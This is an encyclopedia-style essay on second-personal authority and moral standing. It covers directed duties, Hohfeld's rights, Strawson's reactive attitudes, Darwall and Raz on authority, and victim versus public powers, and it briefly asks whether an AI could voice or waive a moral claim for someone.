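# Second-personal authority: who has standing to make a moral claim, and whether an AI can make it for them

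## Rights, duties and the standing to complain

Second-personal authority is the entitlement to make a demand of another person and to hold that person answerable for meeting it. The term comes from the American philosopher Stephen Darwall, who argues in *Bipolar Obligation* (2013) and elsewhere that every account of moral duty needs it. Moral philosophers take much of their vocabulary for the subject from the law, where even a sound complaint must be brought by someone entitled to bring it, and they ask a similar question about everyday moral complaints. AI systems have recently added a new kind of case, since they can voice objections in the name of people who never made them. In September 2026, an Arizona sentence was overturned because of an AI video of the dead victim.

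A promise shows most of what is at issue. In *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, Jonker (2020) imagines promising to help Stephanie move house. When the time comes, the promiser is having coffee with a friend and decides to stay. The friend can object that he really should go, that Stephanie may be relying on him, and that it will hurt her if he does not turn up. Jonker argues that the friend can say anything here that Stephanie could say, and can think less of him in the same way.

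The friend cannot release him from his promise. If she tells him not to worry about it, he is still bound to go, though he would have been free to stay if Stephanie had telephoned that morning and said the same thing. The difference persists after he has broken his word. The friend may get over her irritation, but forgiving him is up to Stephanie, and he should apologise to her. Darwall lists these as the promisee's special prerogatives: she can release the promiser, insist that he keep his promise, claim an apology if he does not, and forgive him.

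A directed duty is a duty that one person owes to another in particular. Darwall calls it a "bipolar obligation" because it has two poles, the person who owes the duty and the person who is owed it. Someone who breaks such a duty does wrong and also wrongs the person who was owed it. But people can call an act wrong without thinking that it wronged anyone. Jonker borrows an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who grants that people ordinarily call it wrong to cut down a redwood just for fun, although the logger has no particular victim to answer to. Darwall thinks the distinction holds whether or not there really are wrongs without victims, because "this was wrong" and "this wronged her" would mean different things even if every wrong act wronged someone.

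Promises are the clearest directed duties because the promiser binds himself to a particular person, but the category is much wider. A stranger who burns down Stephanie's house also wrongs her. A duty is not necessarily owed to whoever has the most at stake. Hedahl (2013), in *The Significance of a Duty's Direction*, supposes that he has promised his couch to Lauren, who has promised her old one to Greg if the new one arrives. Greg has no couch, so he may well lose more than Lauren if Hedahl breaks his promise, but Hedahl would wrong Lauren, not Greg.

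### Claims and powers

Seen from the other end, a directed duty is a right. Wesley Hohfeld, an American jurist of the early twentieth century, made this point about the law. If X has a right that Y stay off X's land, then Y has a duty to X to stay off it, and the two statements describe a single relation. Lawyers of his day used "right" for several other things as well, and Hohfeld wanted to separate them. Fritz and Miller, in *A Standing Asymmetry Between Blame and Forgiveness*, give everyday examples of his four kinds:

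- A claim: a customer who has paid for a coffee has a claim against the barista, who has a duty to serve it.
- A privilege: someone with a permit to carry a concealed gun merely has no duty not to conceal it.
- A power: a governor who can order people to stay at home can change what other people are free to do.
- An immunity: a university cannot dismiss a professor who has tenure.

The right that pairs with a directed duty is the claim, or claim right.

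Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, tried to show what is special about having a right. If Smith owes Jones five dollars, any bystander can claim *that* the money belongs to Jones, but only Jones can claim the money. The contrast is a good one, but as Jonker objects, it assumes what it should explain. Jones's act counts as claiming the money only because Smith already owes it to him, so the example doesn't explain what Jones may do that a bystander may not.

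Hedahl reports doubts about whether duties and claims always come in pairs. A teacher may owe a former student a letter of recommendation, and a traveller may owe a kind stranger thanks, though neither the student nor the stranger has a claim to it. People may also have claims to the basic goods listed in human rights declarations before anyone in particular has a duty to supply them. These cases are difficult for a general theory of rights, but they cast little doubt on the pairing in cases of broken promises and injuries, where there is a definite wrongdoer and victim.

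Hedahl also observes that it is possible to wrong an infant, or a person too ill to understand what is happening. Many would add some animals. None of them can claim or waive anything, so someone can be wronged without being able to complain, and any complaint would have to come from someone else.

Stephanie, by contrast, can end the promiser's duty by telephoning to tell him not to bother. Philosophers call this a normative power, meaning the ability to change what someone owes by an act intended to change it. People use such powers when they promise, consent or release someone from a duty. The intention matters. A vandal who smashes his neighbour's fence comes to owe her a repair, but he does not exercise a normative power, because he did not smash the fence in order to create that duty. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes,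 adds that people have a normative power only where it is valuable for them to have it. On his account, the power to promise is valuable because it lets people commit themselves to one another and so shape their own lives.

H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, said the promisee gains a "temporary authority or sovereignty" over the promiser's will on one specific matter. Consent also illustrates this idea. Darwall asks what would be missing in Nowheresville, Feinberg's imaginary country whose inhabitants have no notion of rights. They might think it wrong to step on people's feet, except on the feet of those who do not mind. But whether someone minds would be just one more fact to consider before stepping. Nobody there could *permit* anyone to step on his foot, because permission requires that the matter be his to decide.

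Some philosophers doubt that a person can create a moral obligation by willing it. David Hume called this one of the most mysterious operations imaginable and compared it to transubstantiation, in which a form of words is supposed to change the nature of bread and wine. He argued instead that promises make sense only within a human convention. Murphy (2025) returns to this dispute in *Against (Natural) Normative Powers* and shows how much once depended on it. The early modern theorist Hugo Grotius had used the fiction of an implicit promise to explain why property and civil law are binding, and John Locke followed him on civil law. If promising is itself a convention, it cannot be what makes those other conventions binding.

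It is less clear how far Hume's doubt threatens Stephanie's authority. Any workable convention of promising would have to let somebody release the promisor, and the promisee is the obvious candidate. Darwall accepts that rule consequentialism, the view that the right rules are those with the best results, would probably give promisees every entitlement they now have. He objects that, on this view, nobody fundamentally owes the promisee anything, because the only real duty is a general one to follow useful rules. Someone who shares Hume's outlook can reply that a useful rule is a sufficient basis for the promisee's authority. The two sides would then agree about what Stephanie may do with her authority but disagree about its source.

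The ability to waive a duty cannot be what makes it owed to a particular person, even though the two go together with most promises. Jonker points out that the duty not to enslave someone holds whatever that person says, yet slavery plainly wrongs the person enslaved. If duties were owed only to people who could waive them, we would have to accept the odd result that breaking a small promise to a woman wrongs her but enslaving her does not.

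Standing is the entitlement to make a given demand or complaint, or to blame. A person can be right that something was wrong and still lack standing to press the matter. The term comes from the courts, where a person without standing cannot bring a suit, but a lack of moral standing does not always invalidate the act in this way. Fritz and Miller observe that people who blame without standing have still blamed, though inappropriately, whereas people who forgive without standing have not forgiven anyone. In their example, a man whose wife will not forgive his affair confesses to a bartender and begs to hear that he is forgiven. The bartender tells him so, but the man remains unforgiven. On their account, this is because forgiving, like releasing someone from an obligation, exercises a normative power that the bartender does not have. A minority of philosophers think that third parties can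 sometimes forgive, though it is hard to believe that this bartender could.

### Resentment, indignation and guilt

Most complaints begin as feelings rather than as assertions of a right. The standard account of these feelings comes from the British philosopher P. F. Strawson's 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*. Strawson asked whether people could go on holding one another responsible if every event, including human action, were determined by earlier events. His answer depended on how people react to the way others treat them. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but in the second case I would feel a resentment that I would not feel in the first. The resentment responds to the other person's attitude as well as to the pain.

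Strawson called such responses reactive attitudes. Gratitude is one of them, but the three that matter for complaints are resentment, indignation and guilt, and each suits a different position. Stephanie, left alone with her boxes, resents what the promiser did. Her neighbour hears about it and feels indignation, although he has lost nothing. The promiser, if he has a conscience, feels guilt. All three people hold the promiser to the regard he ought to have shown Stephanie.

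Resentment, indignation and guilt differ from disgust and dislike because they involve a demand. Strawson wrote that "the making of the demand is the proneness to such attitudes". Darwall describes the demand as a form of address. When we resent someone, we at least implicitly require something of him, which we don't do when we merely feel disgust or contempt. A woman can find a colleague's eating habits revolting without thinking that he owes her better ones. Indignation and guilt also address a demand, even though the indignant person is a bystander and the guilty person makes the demand of himself.

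A demand makes sense only if the person receiving it could recognise it as legitimate and act accordingly. That is why there are two sorts of excuse. Excuses such as "he was pushed" and "he didn't know", Strawson observed, remove resentment over a particular injury but leave the man who caused it as answerable as anyone else. Excuses such as "he's only a child" or "he's a hopeless schizophrenic" give the injured person reason to stop addressing demands to him, at least for the time being. She may then take what Strawson called the objective attitude and regard him as someone to treat, train, manage or avoid. This attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment or forgiveness. Strawson thought we may fight or even negotiate with someone we see wholly in this way, but can only pretend to quarrel or reason with him.

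He also described indignation as resentment on behalf of another, which makes the bystander's feeling sound like a copy of the victim's. Jonker objects that this description assumes the complaint belongs to the victim, which is what needed explaining. Also, if Stephanie's resentment is a moral complaint and not mere annoyance, she must think the promiser would have done wrong by treating anyone else in her position the same way. But then her complaint already contains the general principle behind her neighbour's indignation, and it becomes harder to say what she has that he lacks. Jonker proposes looking beyond the feelings to the apology, redress and forgiveness that may follow.

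### Why it might matter who complains

It is reasonable to ask why it should matter who makes a moral claim, if the claim is correct. The promiser should have gone to help Stephanie, whether she says so, her neighbour does, or nobody does. Someone who wants to know how to behave might think that he needs only the truth and can ignore who states it. Other subjects work this way. In mathematics, for example, the validity of a proof doesn't depend on who gives it.

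The other question is whether an AI can make such a claim on someone's behalf. Suppose an AI system with access to Stephanie's messages writes to the promiser that he has let her down and that she deserves an apology. It is right, and the message is word for word what she would have written. She may have asked for it, she may know nothing about it, or she may have died the week before. Could the AI's objection have the authority that hers would have had, or would it at best be like the remark of the friend over coffee? And if the AI could object for her, could it also have telephoned him that morning and released him from his promise?

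## How a demand differs from advice

When the friend over coffee tells the promiser that he really should go and help Stephanie, he can take it as information, since she may have noticed something he has overlooked or would rather not think about. He can also take it as a demand from someone who will think less of him if he stays. It matters in both cases whether she is right, but her standing matters only if she is making a demand.

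Darwall builds his account of morality on the difference between a demand and advice. *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* (Darwall, 2007), which condenses the argument of his 2006 book *The Second-Person Standpoint*, introduces this difference with the example of a man standing on someone's foot. If that person is a woman, she has two ways to give him a reason to move.

The woman can get the man to see that she is in pain and to feel sorry for her. He will then regard her pain as bad and see a reason to stop it. A bystander who could shove him aside would have the same reason, though the man is better placed to act on it. She could convey this reason without speaking to him, just by grimacing or whimpering. If he moves, he does so because pain is bad, not on her authority.

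Or she can demand that he get off her foot. She may do this as the person whose foot it is, claiming a right against him, which Darwall calls her individual authority. She may also do it as a member of the moral community, meaning everyone who can hold others and themselves to moral demands. This is her representative authority, and any bystander has it too. Either way, the man can accept the reason her demand gives him only if he accepts that she is entitled to make the demand. He must then also accept that she will have grounds for complaint if he stays put. Darwall calls such a reason second-personal because it depends on what one person can demand of another.

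The two reasons can differ on what the man should do. Suppose that if he trod on one person's foot, the sight would shock a second man into not treading on somebody else's. If only pain counted, he would have no reason to prefer either option, since one foot gets hurt either way. But people demand that he keep off their feet himself, and he can't meet that demand by preventing another man's offence. *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will* (Darwall, 2006) gives a case of this form about interfering with people's choices. Philosophers call the reason to reduce pain agent-neutral, since anyone can have it, and the reason not to cause it oneself agent-relative.

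However, not every agent-relative reason is second-personal. Darwall imagines a man who has made it an absolute rule never to step on anyone's foot. He gives the rule more weight than anything else in his life, but he denies that he answers to anybody for keeping it, even to God. His conduct would be faultless, but according to Darwall he would not be respecting other people, because he would not recognise their authority to demand that he avoid their feet.

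Logic is similar. Someone who accepts the premises of an argument but rejects what follows from them breaks a requirement of reason, but a stranger has no standing to demand that he stop. Two people trying to work something out together can demand logic of each other, and Darwall thinks this is because they have taken on a common task. So there can be requirements that nobody is entitled to enforce, even by complaining.

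Darwall does not think moral obligations can be like that. He follows John Stuart Mill, who held that we call an act wrong only if we think the person deserves some punishment for it, even if only from his own conscience. In *What Are Moral Reasons?*, Darwall (2017) again ties obligation to accountability, and argues that there can be moral reasons to do something that isn't obligatory. A critic could reply that Darwall is stipulating what a word means, and that the man with the rule may call himself "obligated" if he likes. But something is still wrong with the man's outlook. If he slips and lands on the woman's foot, he will be upset at having broken his rule, and he won't see why he should apologise to her.

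### The circle of four notions

Darwall defines the idea of a second-personal reason together with three others:

- Authority to demand: the woman has this over the man if her valid demands give him a second-personal reason to comply and he is answerable to her for complying.
- Valid demand: a demand is valid if it is one that a person with such authority is entitled to make.
- Accountability to someone: the man is accountable to the woman if she has the authority to make some valid demand of him.
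- Second-personal reason: the man has one if his reason to act comes from a valid demand for which he is accountable.

Authority, valid demands, second-personal reasons and accountability each imply the other three. If the woman has authority over where the man puts his foot, she can validly demand something of him. Her entitlement to it is a reason for him to move, and he has to answer to her if he doesn't. If we know only that he has to answer to her, she must be entitled to call him to account for something, so there is something she can demand and he has a reason to do it. A valid demand requires someone with the authority to make it, and a second-personal reason has to come from a valid demand.

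Darwall's definitions are deliberately circular, much as nobody could explain what a seller is without mentioning buyers and sales. He concludes that no set of premises can establish any of the four notions unless it already contains one of them. Even if we listed every benefit of a world in which people kept off one another's feet, it would not follow that anyone was entitled to demand it. Darwall doesn't think this refutes utilitarianism, because a utilitarian can still argue that people should demand whatever does the most good, so long as she assumes from the start that they have some authority to make demands. But the circularity supports a weaker conclusion than he suggests, because four notions that imply one another might still be established together by something outside the circle.

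The man has his reason even if the woman says nothing. She may be asleep, or may not have noticed him yet. His reason depends on her being able to make the demand with authority. But critics such as R. Jay Wallace have asked what claimants add if the duty already binds before they demand anything.

Advice lies outside the circle because, Darwall argues, an adviser makes a claim only on the other person's beliefs, even though advice is often about what to do. He takes the distinction from Thomas Hobbes, who separated counsel from command. If I doubt a piece of advice, I naturally ask whether the adviser knows what she is talking about. Even a sworn witness, who has some right to expect people to listen to her, loses her claim on their belief if she turns out to be unreliable. The woman with the sore foot doesn't have to be an expert on anything, because her authority is practical, which means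 she has the standing to make a demand. An adviser has epistemic authority, which means she is a reliable source on what is true.

Darwall illustrates the difference with a middle-aged woman whose parents keep urging her to eat her broccoli. He allows that they may have thought carefully, taken into account how much running her own life matters to her, and still concluded that she would be better off eating it. She could argue that they have miscalculated, and she might lose. But she could also tell them to stop because what she eats is up to her, and that holds whether or not they are right about the broccoli. The parents of a small child can reasonably give its protests much less weight. Darwall thinks paternalism towards adults is primarily a failure of respect, and would be one even if the paternalists never made mistakes.

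Standing to make a demand can also be small and temporary. In *from the second person*, an interview with Marshall, Darwall used the interview itself as his example. Marshall's questions gave him a reason to answer because he had agreed to take part. Without that agreement, Marshall could not have sent him such a long list and expected replies.

### What a person who makes a demand takes for granted

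A mugger also tells people what to do, and they generally have good reason to comply. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart said a gunman *obliges* his victim to hand over the money but does not *obligate* him. Darwall makes the same point about respect. A boxer respects his opponent's left jab, but not in the way a citizen respects the law. To explain the difference, Darwall sets out what people assume when they make a sincere demand, and names three of his points after earlier philosophers.

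Strawson's point is that the good effects of blaming someone can't justify holding him responsible. Suppose the promiser failed to reach Stephanie because a car knocked him down on the way. Blaming him might still do a lot of good if the story spread and made his friends more punctual, but that would only be a reason to *pretend* he was to blame. Darwall calls this a reason of the wrong kind. A reason of the right kind has to show that the person blaming him has a legitimate complaint.

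The seventeenth-century German jurist Samuel Pufendorf thought that moral duties were God's commands. He also saw that people who obey God only because they fear hell are responding to a threat, like the gunman's victim. To be under an obligation, they must be able to recognise that God is entitled to command them, and they must be able to blame themselves if they disobey. Darwall extends this condition to all accountability. Anyone who holds another person responsible must suppose that the other person can hold himself responsible.

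The third point comes from the German philosopher J. G. Fichte, who described a claim on another person as a "summons" addressed to someone who is free to decide how to respond. On Darwall's reading, anyone who issues such a summons treats herself and the other person as sharing the competence and authority it requires. In the interview *Morality from the second-person standpoint*, Darwall (2006) applies this to requests, entreaties and reproaches as well as stern commands.

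A person has what Darwall calls second-personal competence if he can recognise a legitimate demand, act on it because it is legitimate, and hold himself accountable for doing so. This definition explains the exemptions Strawson described for small children and the severely ill, but it leaves open whether an AI system could ever have this competence.

A person needs to understand much less to be given advice. A doctor can believe that a patient has good reason to take his pills without assuming that he could ever understand why. She can simply say "Trust me", since the pills will do him good either way. The woman cannot treat the man on her foot like this if she means to hold him answerable. She has to assume that he can see for himself that he should move, or at least that he could once she pointed it out. Darwall asks how she could hold him responsible for acting on reasons that he was unable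 to appreciate. So some good advice could not also be a fair demand, because the person who gets it cannot understand the reasons behind it.

Darwall's claims apply only to demands that hold someone answerable. Someone who shouts at a dog to get off the sofa is not normally making such a demand. She just wants the dog off the sofa, and does not think it owes her an explanation.

### From the sergeant's order to equal authority

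Besides describing what it takes to make a demand of someone, Darwall wants to show that anyone who makes one has committed herself to the equal authority of all persons. If he is right, that settles much of the question of who has standing, because everyone with second-personal competence has it.

He tests the idea on a relationship that is plainly unequal. A sergeant orders a private to do ten push-ups, and the private has no standing to order her to do any. Darwall's argument runs roughly as follows:

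1. The sergeant is holding the private responsible for doing the push-ups. She must therefore think that he would be to blame if he refused without an excuse.
2. If she blames him, she thinks that he ought to be able to see his fault for himself. She assumes that he can look at his conduct from a point of view that they share, and make the same demand of himself.
3. The private therefore has some authority too, since he is entitled to hold himself to account.
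4. He has it because he is a free and rational person who can give and respond to reasons of this kind. The sergeant is such a person as well. Her rank adds to her authority, but underneath it is an authority that they have in common.

As Korsgaard (2007) puts the conclusion in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, the sergeant commands the private as a person who happens to be a soldier, so the sergeant cannot reasonably order him to do something incompatible with his dignity as a person. Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, adds that if the argument works, anyone of whom we make demands can make demands of us, and we can't choose whose claims count.

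The fourth step does not follow from the third. The third step gives the private the same authority over himself that the sergeant has over him, but no authority over the sergeant. A runner and the coach she hires both have the authority to hold her to her training plan, but she has no say in how far the coach runs. The American philosopher Gary Watson made much the same criticism in *Morality as Equal Accountability*, his commentary on Darwall's book in the 2007 symposium that also included Korsgaard's paper.

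In the book, Darwall says that the most natural way to understand a demand like the woman's is that it rests on relations between free and rational persons as such. If so, the private's authority over himself would be one instance of an authority that every person has over every other. But most authority is much narrower. A teacher, for example, can set homework for her own class but not for the class next door. To explain why the private can hold himself to account, we only need to give him authority over his own conduct.

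Darwall's better reply concerns punishment. Suppose the private seems about to disobey, and the sergeant reminds him that she can put him in detention. She must see a difference between this reminder and the same threat from someone with no right to detain him. Darwall argues that the second threat would violate the private's own standing, because it would be an attempt to control him by force. So the sergeant has to accept that the private has a claim against other people, herself included, not to be coerced without authority. This claim is the kind of authority that was missing. But the reply works only if the sergeant already believes that unauthorised threats *wrong* the private. She might believe instead that they breach army regulations, and that she would have to answer for them to her colonel rather than to the private.

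Korsgaard describes a pair of soldiers, a commander and a subordinate, who would be even harder for Darwall to deal with. Both think that it is simply good for inferiors to obey superiors, and that rank is enough to entitle a superior to demand obedience. Darwall would answer that the goodness of an arrangement never entitles anyone to make demands. But the soldiers believe that rank in particular does justify command, submission and accountability. They can give orders, obey them and blame each other for lapses without thinking of themselves as equals. Most demands outside morality rest on an established relation of authority, so if the soldiers' view is coherent, the presuppositions of ordinary demands won't lead anyone to moral equality.

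Slave owners gave orders and were furious when slaves disobeyed, but few of them concluded that their slaves had equal authority. Korsgaard notes that Darwall is reluctant to accuse the owners of a conceptual confusion. She thinks he should accuse them of something like it, since an owner who gives a slave an order relies on the slave's ability to understand and respond to reasons while treating him as a mere object. That seems right as a criticism of slavery, but it is harder to believe that the owner implicitly conceded equality by giving the order.

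Korsgaard also asks why anyone has to make demands. Darwall describes a "naive practical reasoner", who pursues whatever strikes him as good and never thinks about what anyone is entitled to. He uses this character against Kant, to show that a person can deliberate rationally without committing himself to the moral law. But if such a person is possible, holding people accountable seems optional. Korsgaard reports two replies. The first is that holding people accountable is psychologically very hard to avoid; even Stalin felt resentment and tried to justify himself. Darwall concedes that this doesn't settle the philosophical question. The second is that someone who never took part in holding people accountable would miss reasons that the rest of us can see from our wider point of view. Korsgaard asks whether this person already has those reasons or would acquire them only by joining in. If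 they already have them, it is unclear how they could find out without some prior reason to join in.

Korsgaard's own account starts with one person deliberating. Anyone who notices that she is tempted to do something can ask whether she should, and in answering she gives herself an order and is answerable to herself for following it. Anyone who deliberates must do this. But Korsgaard admits that this alone shows only that I owe it to *myself* to treat you properly. She thinks we need Darwall's second-personal reasons to explain how I could owe it to you.

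The argument for equality is much weaker than the account of what a demand is. A reader can accept the circle of four notions, and Pufendorf's distinction between obligations and threats, while believing in human equality on other grounds. Darwall needs only the circle and the distinction for his dispute with Joseph Raz.

### Raz's alternative

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz tried to explain authority in terms of the reasons people have before anyone tells them what to do. McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, quotes his central claim, the normal justification thesis. On this thesis, the normal way to show that A has authority over B is to show that B would probably act better on his own reasons by accepting A's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to act on those reasons directly. Philosophers call this a service account, because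 it holds that an authority exists to help the people under it do what they already have reason to do.

If B accepts a directive as binding, he treats it as what Raz calls a pre-emptive reason. The directive replaces at least some of his other considerations, so he doesn't weigh it alongside them. McBride gives the example of a legislator who decides which side of the road people should drive on. Drivers already have good reason to avoid collisions, and they will avoid more of them by following the rule than by using their own judgement. So the legislator has authority over them in this matter.

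If Raz is right, authority does not need Darwall's circle. The thesis refers only to B's reasons and how well he acts on them, not to demands or accountability. Darwall therefore looked for a case where the thesis gives the wrong answer, and McBride reproduces the one he published in 2010. Darwall has good reasons to save for his retirement. Suppose he would act on them best by following a financial expert's directives and treating her as entitled to direct him, rather than just as someone worth listening to. She then meets Raz's condition. But if he ignores her and spends the money on a boat, he has only been imprudent. She can tell him what he should do, but she has no standing to demand that he do it.

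The example is awkward for Raz because he says elsewhere in the same book that people who exercise authority appeal to a duty to obey. Darwall objects that nothing in the normal justification thesis could produce such a duty. Speaking to Marshall, he said that Raz fails to distinguish whether it would be desirable to treat someone as an authority from whether that person really has authority. This is Strawson's point again. Believing that the plane is safe might calm a nervous passenger, but that benefit is not evidence that the plane is safe.

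Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, agrees with Raz that legitimate directives pre-empt other reasons, and explains this by accountability. If a sergeant orders a private to do push-ups, and the private is accountable to the sergeant for doing them, the private isn't free to reconsider whether they are a good idea.

A defender of Raz can deny that the thesis makes the mistake Darwall describes. Raz may be explaining what it is to *have* authority, rather than inferring that A is an authority because it would be useful to treat A as one. On that reading, A's authority consists in that usefulness and isn't a further fact that the usefulness is evidence for. This is a fair reply to the charge of bad inference, but it doesn't explain why the financial expert would be entitled to obedience.

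Raz (2010), in *On Respect, Authority & Neutrality*, treats the criticism as a far-reaching challenge to his view of how values give people reasons. As McBride quotes him, he agrees that the expert in the example has no practical authority. She has epistemic authority, so Darwall should believe that the fund she recommends is the best one. But once he believes this, she no longer knows better than he does what he should do, so she no longer meets the condition in the thesis.

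McBride finds two principles behind this answer. First, A does not meet the condition on a matter if, once A has given the instruction, B knows as much about it as A does. Second, B must be able to know that A knows better, so an expert whose expertise nobody could detect would have no authority over anyone.

The legislator passes this test because she does more than pass on knowledge. Until she chose a side of the road, there was no right answer for her to know. Raz's standard cases of authority are like this. In some, the authority coordinates people, and in others it draws an exact line where reason supports only a vague one. For example, everyone can see that driving too fast through a village is dangerous, but somebody has to set the speed limit.

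Raz's reply gives him the right verdict about the expert, but it seems to miss part of the example. His thesis is about how well people act on their reasons, but his reply is about what they know. A man can be convinced that he should put his money in the pension fund and still buy the boat. If he would resist the boat only by thinking of the expert's advice as an order, he acts on his reasons better by treating her as an authority, even after he has learned everything she knows about the matter. Darwall stipulated such a case. Raz would have to say either that she has authority over this weak-willed saver, which is implausible, or that the thesis needs a further condition. McBride does not try to decide whether the reply succeeds, but he reports that Raz never saw his own account as a competitor to Darwall's. Raz allowed that he might have left something out, perhaps that only second-personal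 reasons can be duties, though he doubted that adding it would improve his account.

### A perfectly reliable adviser

Suppose now that the promiser has an aunt who he knows is never wrong about what people morally ought to do. He calls her from the café to ask whether he may stay. She tells him to leave at once and help Stephanie.

On Darwall's account, the aunt's answer is conclusive evidence that the promiser has to go, and he should believe it even if he can't follow her reasoning. But his promise already obliged him to go before he rang her, and her telling him so doesn't mean he owes it to her as well. If he stays, he wrongs Stephanie, and he is foolish to ignore his aunt. She may blame him because she is a member of the moral community, but so may the friend across the table, who is often wrong about morality. The aunt's perfect record makes her complaint more likely to be correct,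 but it gives her no more standing than the friend to make it.

A reference book with the same record would give him equally good evidence, but nobody is answerable to a book. People wouldn't be answerable to an AI system that was never wrong either, unless it also had the competence to take part in holding people accountable.

Raz would come to the same practical conclusion. Once the promiser believes his aunt, he knows what she knows about whether to leave, and her always being right gives her no practical authority over him. If he couldn't tell that she was reliable, she would fail Raz's test even sooner. Darwall and Raz therefore agree that the promiser should heed his aunt, but that she has no right to his obedience just because she knows better.

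They are more likely to disagree if the aunt settles something that was previously open. Suppose four friends have promised to help Stephanie, who needs two of them in the morning and two in the afternoon, and nobody minds who comes when. The aunt assigns the promiser to the morning. Neither time was the right one for him before she spoke, but he is now more likely to keep his promise properly by following her rota than by guessing what the other three will do. This is close to the legislator's choice of a side of the road, and Raz has grounds for saying that the aunt's instruction binds the promiser.

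Darwall can agree that the promiser should turn up in the morning. The others are counting on it, and if he arrives after lunch, Stephanie and whoever had to carry the wardrobe alone can complain. But Darwall would ask why the promiser should have to answer to his aunt. If the four friends had asked her to organise the day, she would have some standing to tell him off for upsetting her arrangements. If she had drawn up the rota uninvited, it is hard to see why she would have more standing than anyone else, however useful the rota was. The friends could have solved the same problem by tossing a coin, and that would not have given the coin authority over them.

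Finally, the promiser may believe his aunt and still not get out of his chair. If he knows this about himself, it may help him to imagine that she has ordered him to go. On the wording of Raz's thesis, that seems to count towards her having authority over him, although Raz's reply about the financial expert suggests he would not want to say so. For Darwall, imagining the order is a useful way for the promiser to get himself to Stephanie's house, and he will still have to apologise to Stephanie if it fails.

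## What only the victim may do and what anyone may do

If the promiser stays in the café, Stephanie, her neighbour, his friend and his aunt can all blame him. Stephanie could let the matter drop on her own, but if the other three agreed to let it drop, he would still owe her an apology.

In Darwall's terms, the promisee would be using her individual authority, while anyone who blames the promiser uses the representative authority that members of the moral community share. Darwall holds that a victim can use both at once, so a woman whose foot a man is standing on may tell him to move both on her own behalf and on the community's.

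### What belongs to the victim

Individual authority consists of several powers. Stephanie can release the promiser, insist that he come, accept or refuse his apology, and forgive him. She can also consent to something that would otherwise wrong her, such as his going through her private papers to pack them. If he doesn't come, she can seek redress, perhaps by asking him to pay for the removal men she had to hire.

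Darwall calls this authority discretionary because Stephanie decides whether to use any of it. In *Civil Recourse as Mutual Accountability* (2011), Stephen and Julian Darwall add that a victim may combine her responses as she likes. For example, Stephanie could take the money for the removal men and never forgive him, or forgive him and still send him the bill.

Without this discretion, the powers would hardly be hers. If Stephanie had to consent whenever a committee of sensible people thought she should, her consent would only record the committee's decision. Other people can still criticise how she uses her discretion. If a man has promised her he will come but has a heavy cold, she might be petty to insist. Her neighbour could tell her so, but could not release him from his promise.

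An apology also has to be addressed to the victim. Darwall imagines a victim who finds, in the wrongdoer's diary, a full admission of guilt and a sincere expression of regret. The entry is not an apology, because he addressed it to nobody, though the same words might have been one if he had written them to her. By apologising, he would accept that she in particular can call him to account. On forgiveness, Darwall follows the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler, who thought that a victim who forgives somehow moves past her resentment. The neighbour feels only indignation, so he has no resentment to move past. Darwall allows that people close to a victim may have some standing to forgive, but he says it is not the same as hers.

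Darwall also uses resentment to identify directed duties in general. He argues that an act breaks a duty to someone if and only if it would warrant her resentment when done without excuse. This works in clear cases, but resentment is easy to confuse with other kinds of hurt. Lewis (2019), in *The moral nexus, by R. Jay Wallace*, describes someone who suggests a week's walking holiday to a friend, who says he would rather spend his leave with some new people. She feels let down and thinks he should make it up to her, though she accepts that he was within his rights. Lewis means the case as a difficulty for Wallace, but it also limits Darwall's use of resentment, because we have to know whether the friend wronged her before we can tell whether her hurt is resentment or disappointment.

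Michael Thompson, a philosopher whom Darwall draws on, studies directed duties by looking at the sentences people use to describe them. Some moral sentences involve only one person and an act, such as "it is wrong for the promiser to stay" or "he may go". Others involve two people, such as "he wronged Stephanie by staying", "he has a duty to her" or "she has a right against him". Thompson compares these two people to the opposing poles of an electrical apparatus, with a current passing between them. He calls this structure "bipolar normativity" and the concepts that belong to it "dikaiological", from the Greek for justice.

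Thompson finds the same structure in law, custom and games, so it does not have to be moral. Friedrich Nietzsche accepted debts between buyers and sellers and expected unpaid creditors to be angry and retaliate. He objected only when people began to moralise these debts and to think that a defaulter should have a guilty conscience. Darwall replies that Nietzsche's debts are not directed moral duties, because nobody does wrong by failing to pay them. That is reasonable as a definition, but Nietzsche's creditor still has a claim against one particular person without any moral community behind him, so Darwall still needs an argument that moral claims are different.

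### What belongs to everyone

Representative authority doesn't depend on who someone is or how they are related to the wrongdoer. Someone who breaks a promise has it as much as anyone else, and he uses it on himself when he feels guilty.

Darwall says that this authority is not discretionary. He presumably means that whether the promiser is to blame does not depend on what anyone chooses, not that everyone who hears about a broken promise must be indignant. If the neighbour overlooks it because he is fond of the promiser, the promiser is no less at fault, and other people may still blame him. If the neighbour does blame him, the neighbour applies a standard that anyone could apply, including the promiser. Had Stephanie released the promiser in time, he would have done nothing wrong by staying, but even she cannot change the fact that he did wrong by forgiving him afterwards.

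Representative authority is also limited to the attitude of blame, as Darwall stresses in *Why Obligations Can't Be Bipolar (Directed) All the Way Down*. Someone who reads about a crime in the newspaper can blame the criminal as fittingly as the victim can. It does not follow that the reader may write to the criminal and tell him so, and Darwall thinks that victims may well have greater standing to blame people openly.

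Darwall reserves complaint and objection for the victim. He argues that both are addressed to another person, which is why people often blame themselves but nobody lodges a complaint with himself. The neighbour could "object" in the everyday sense to what the promiser did, but in Darwall's usage he would only be expressing blame. His right to feel that blame would not settle whether he was entitled to express it.

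### Lawsuits and prosecutions

The law makes a similar division. Suppose a stranger burns down Stephanie's house. She can sue him in tort, the part of private law that deals with injuries people do to one another, settle with him, or leave him alone. If she chooses not to sue, the state and other citizens generally cannot sue in her place. But the state can prosecute him for arson, and she cannot stop the prosecution by saying she no longer minds, because that decision belongs to the people and their representatives. Darwall points out that John Locke drew much the same line for a world without governments, where only the victim would have a right to compensation but everyone would have a right to punish.

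The parallel between criminal law and morality works better for the victim than for the public. Prosecutors in many countries may drop a case because the evidence is weak or because a trial would do more harm than good, but nobody in the moral community can drop a charge on everyone else's behalf. In both law and morality, the victim does not control the public response.

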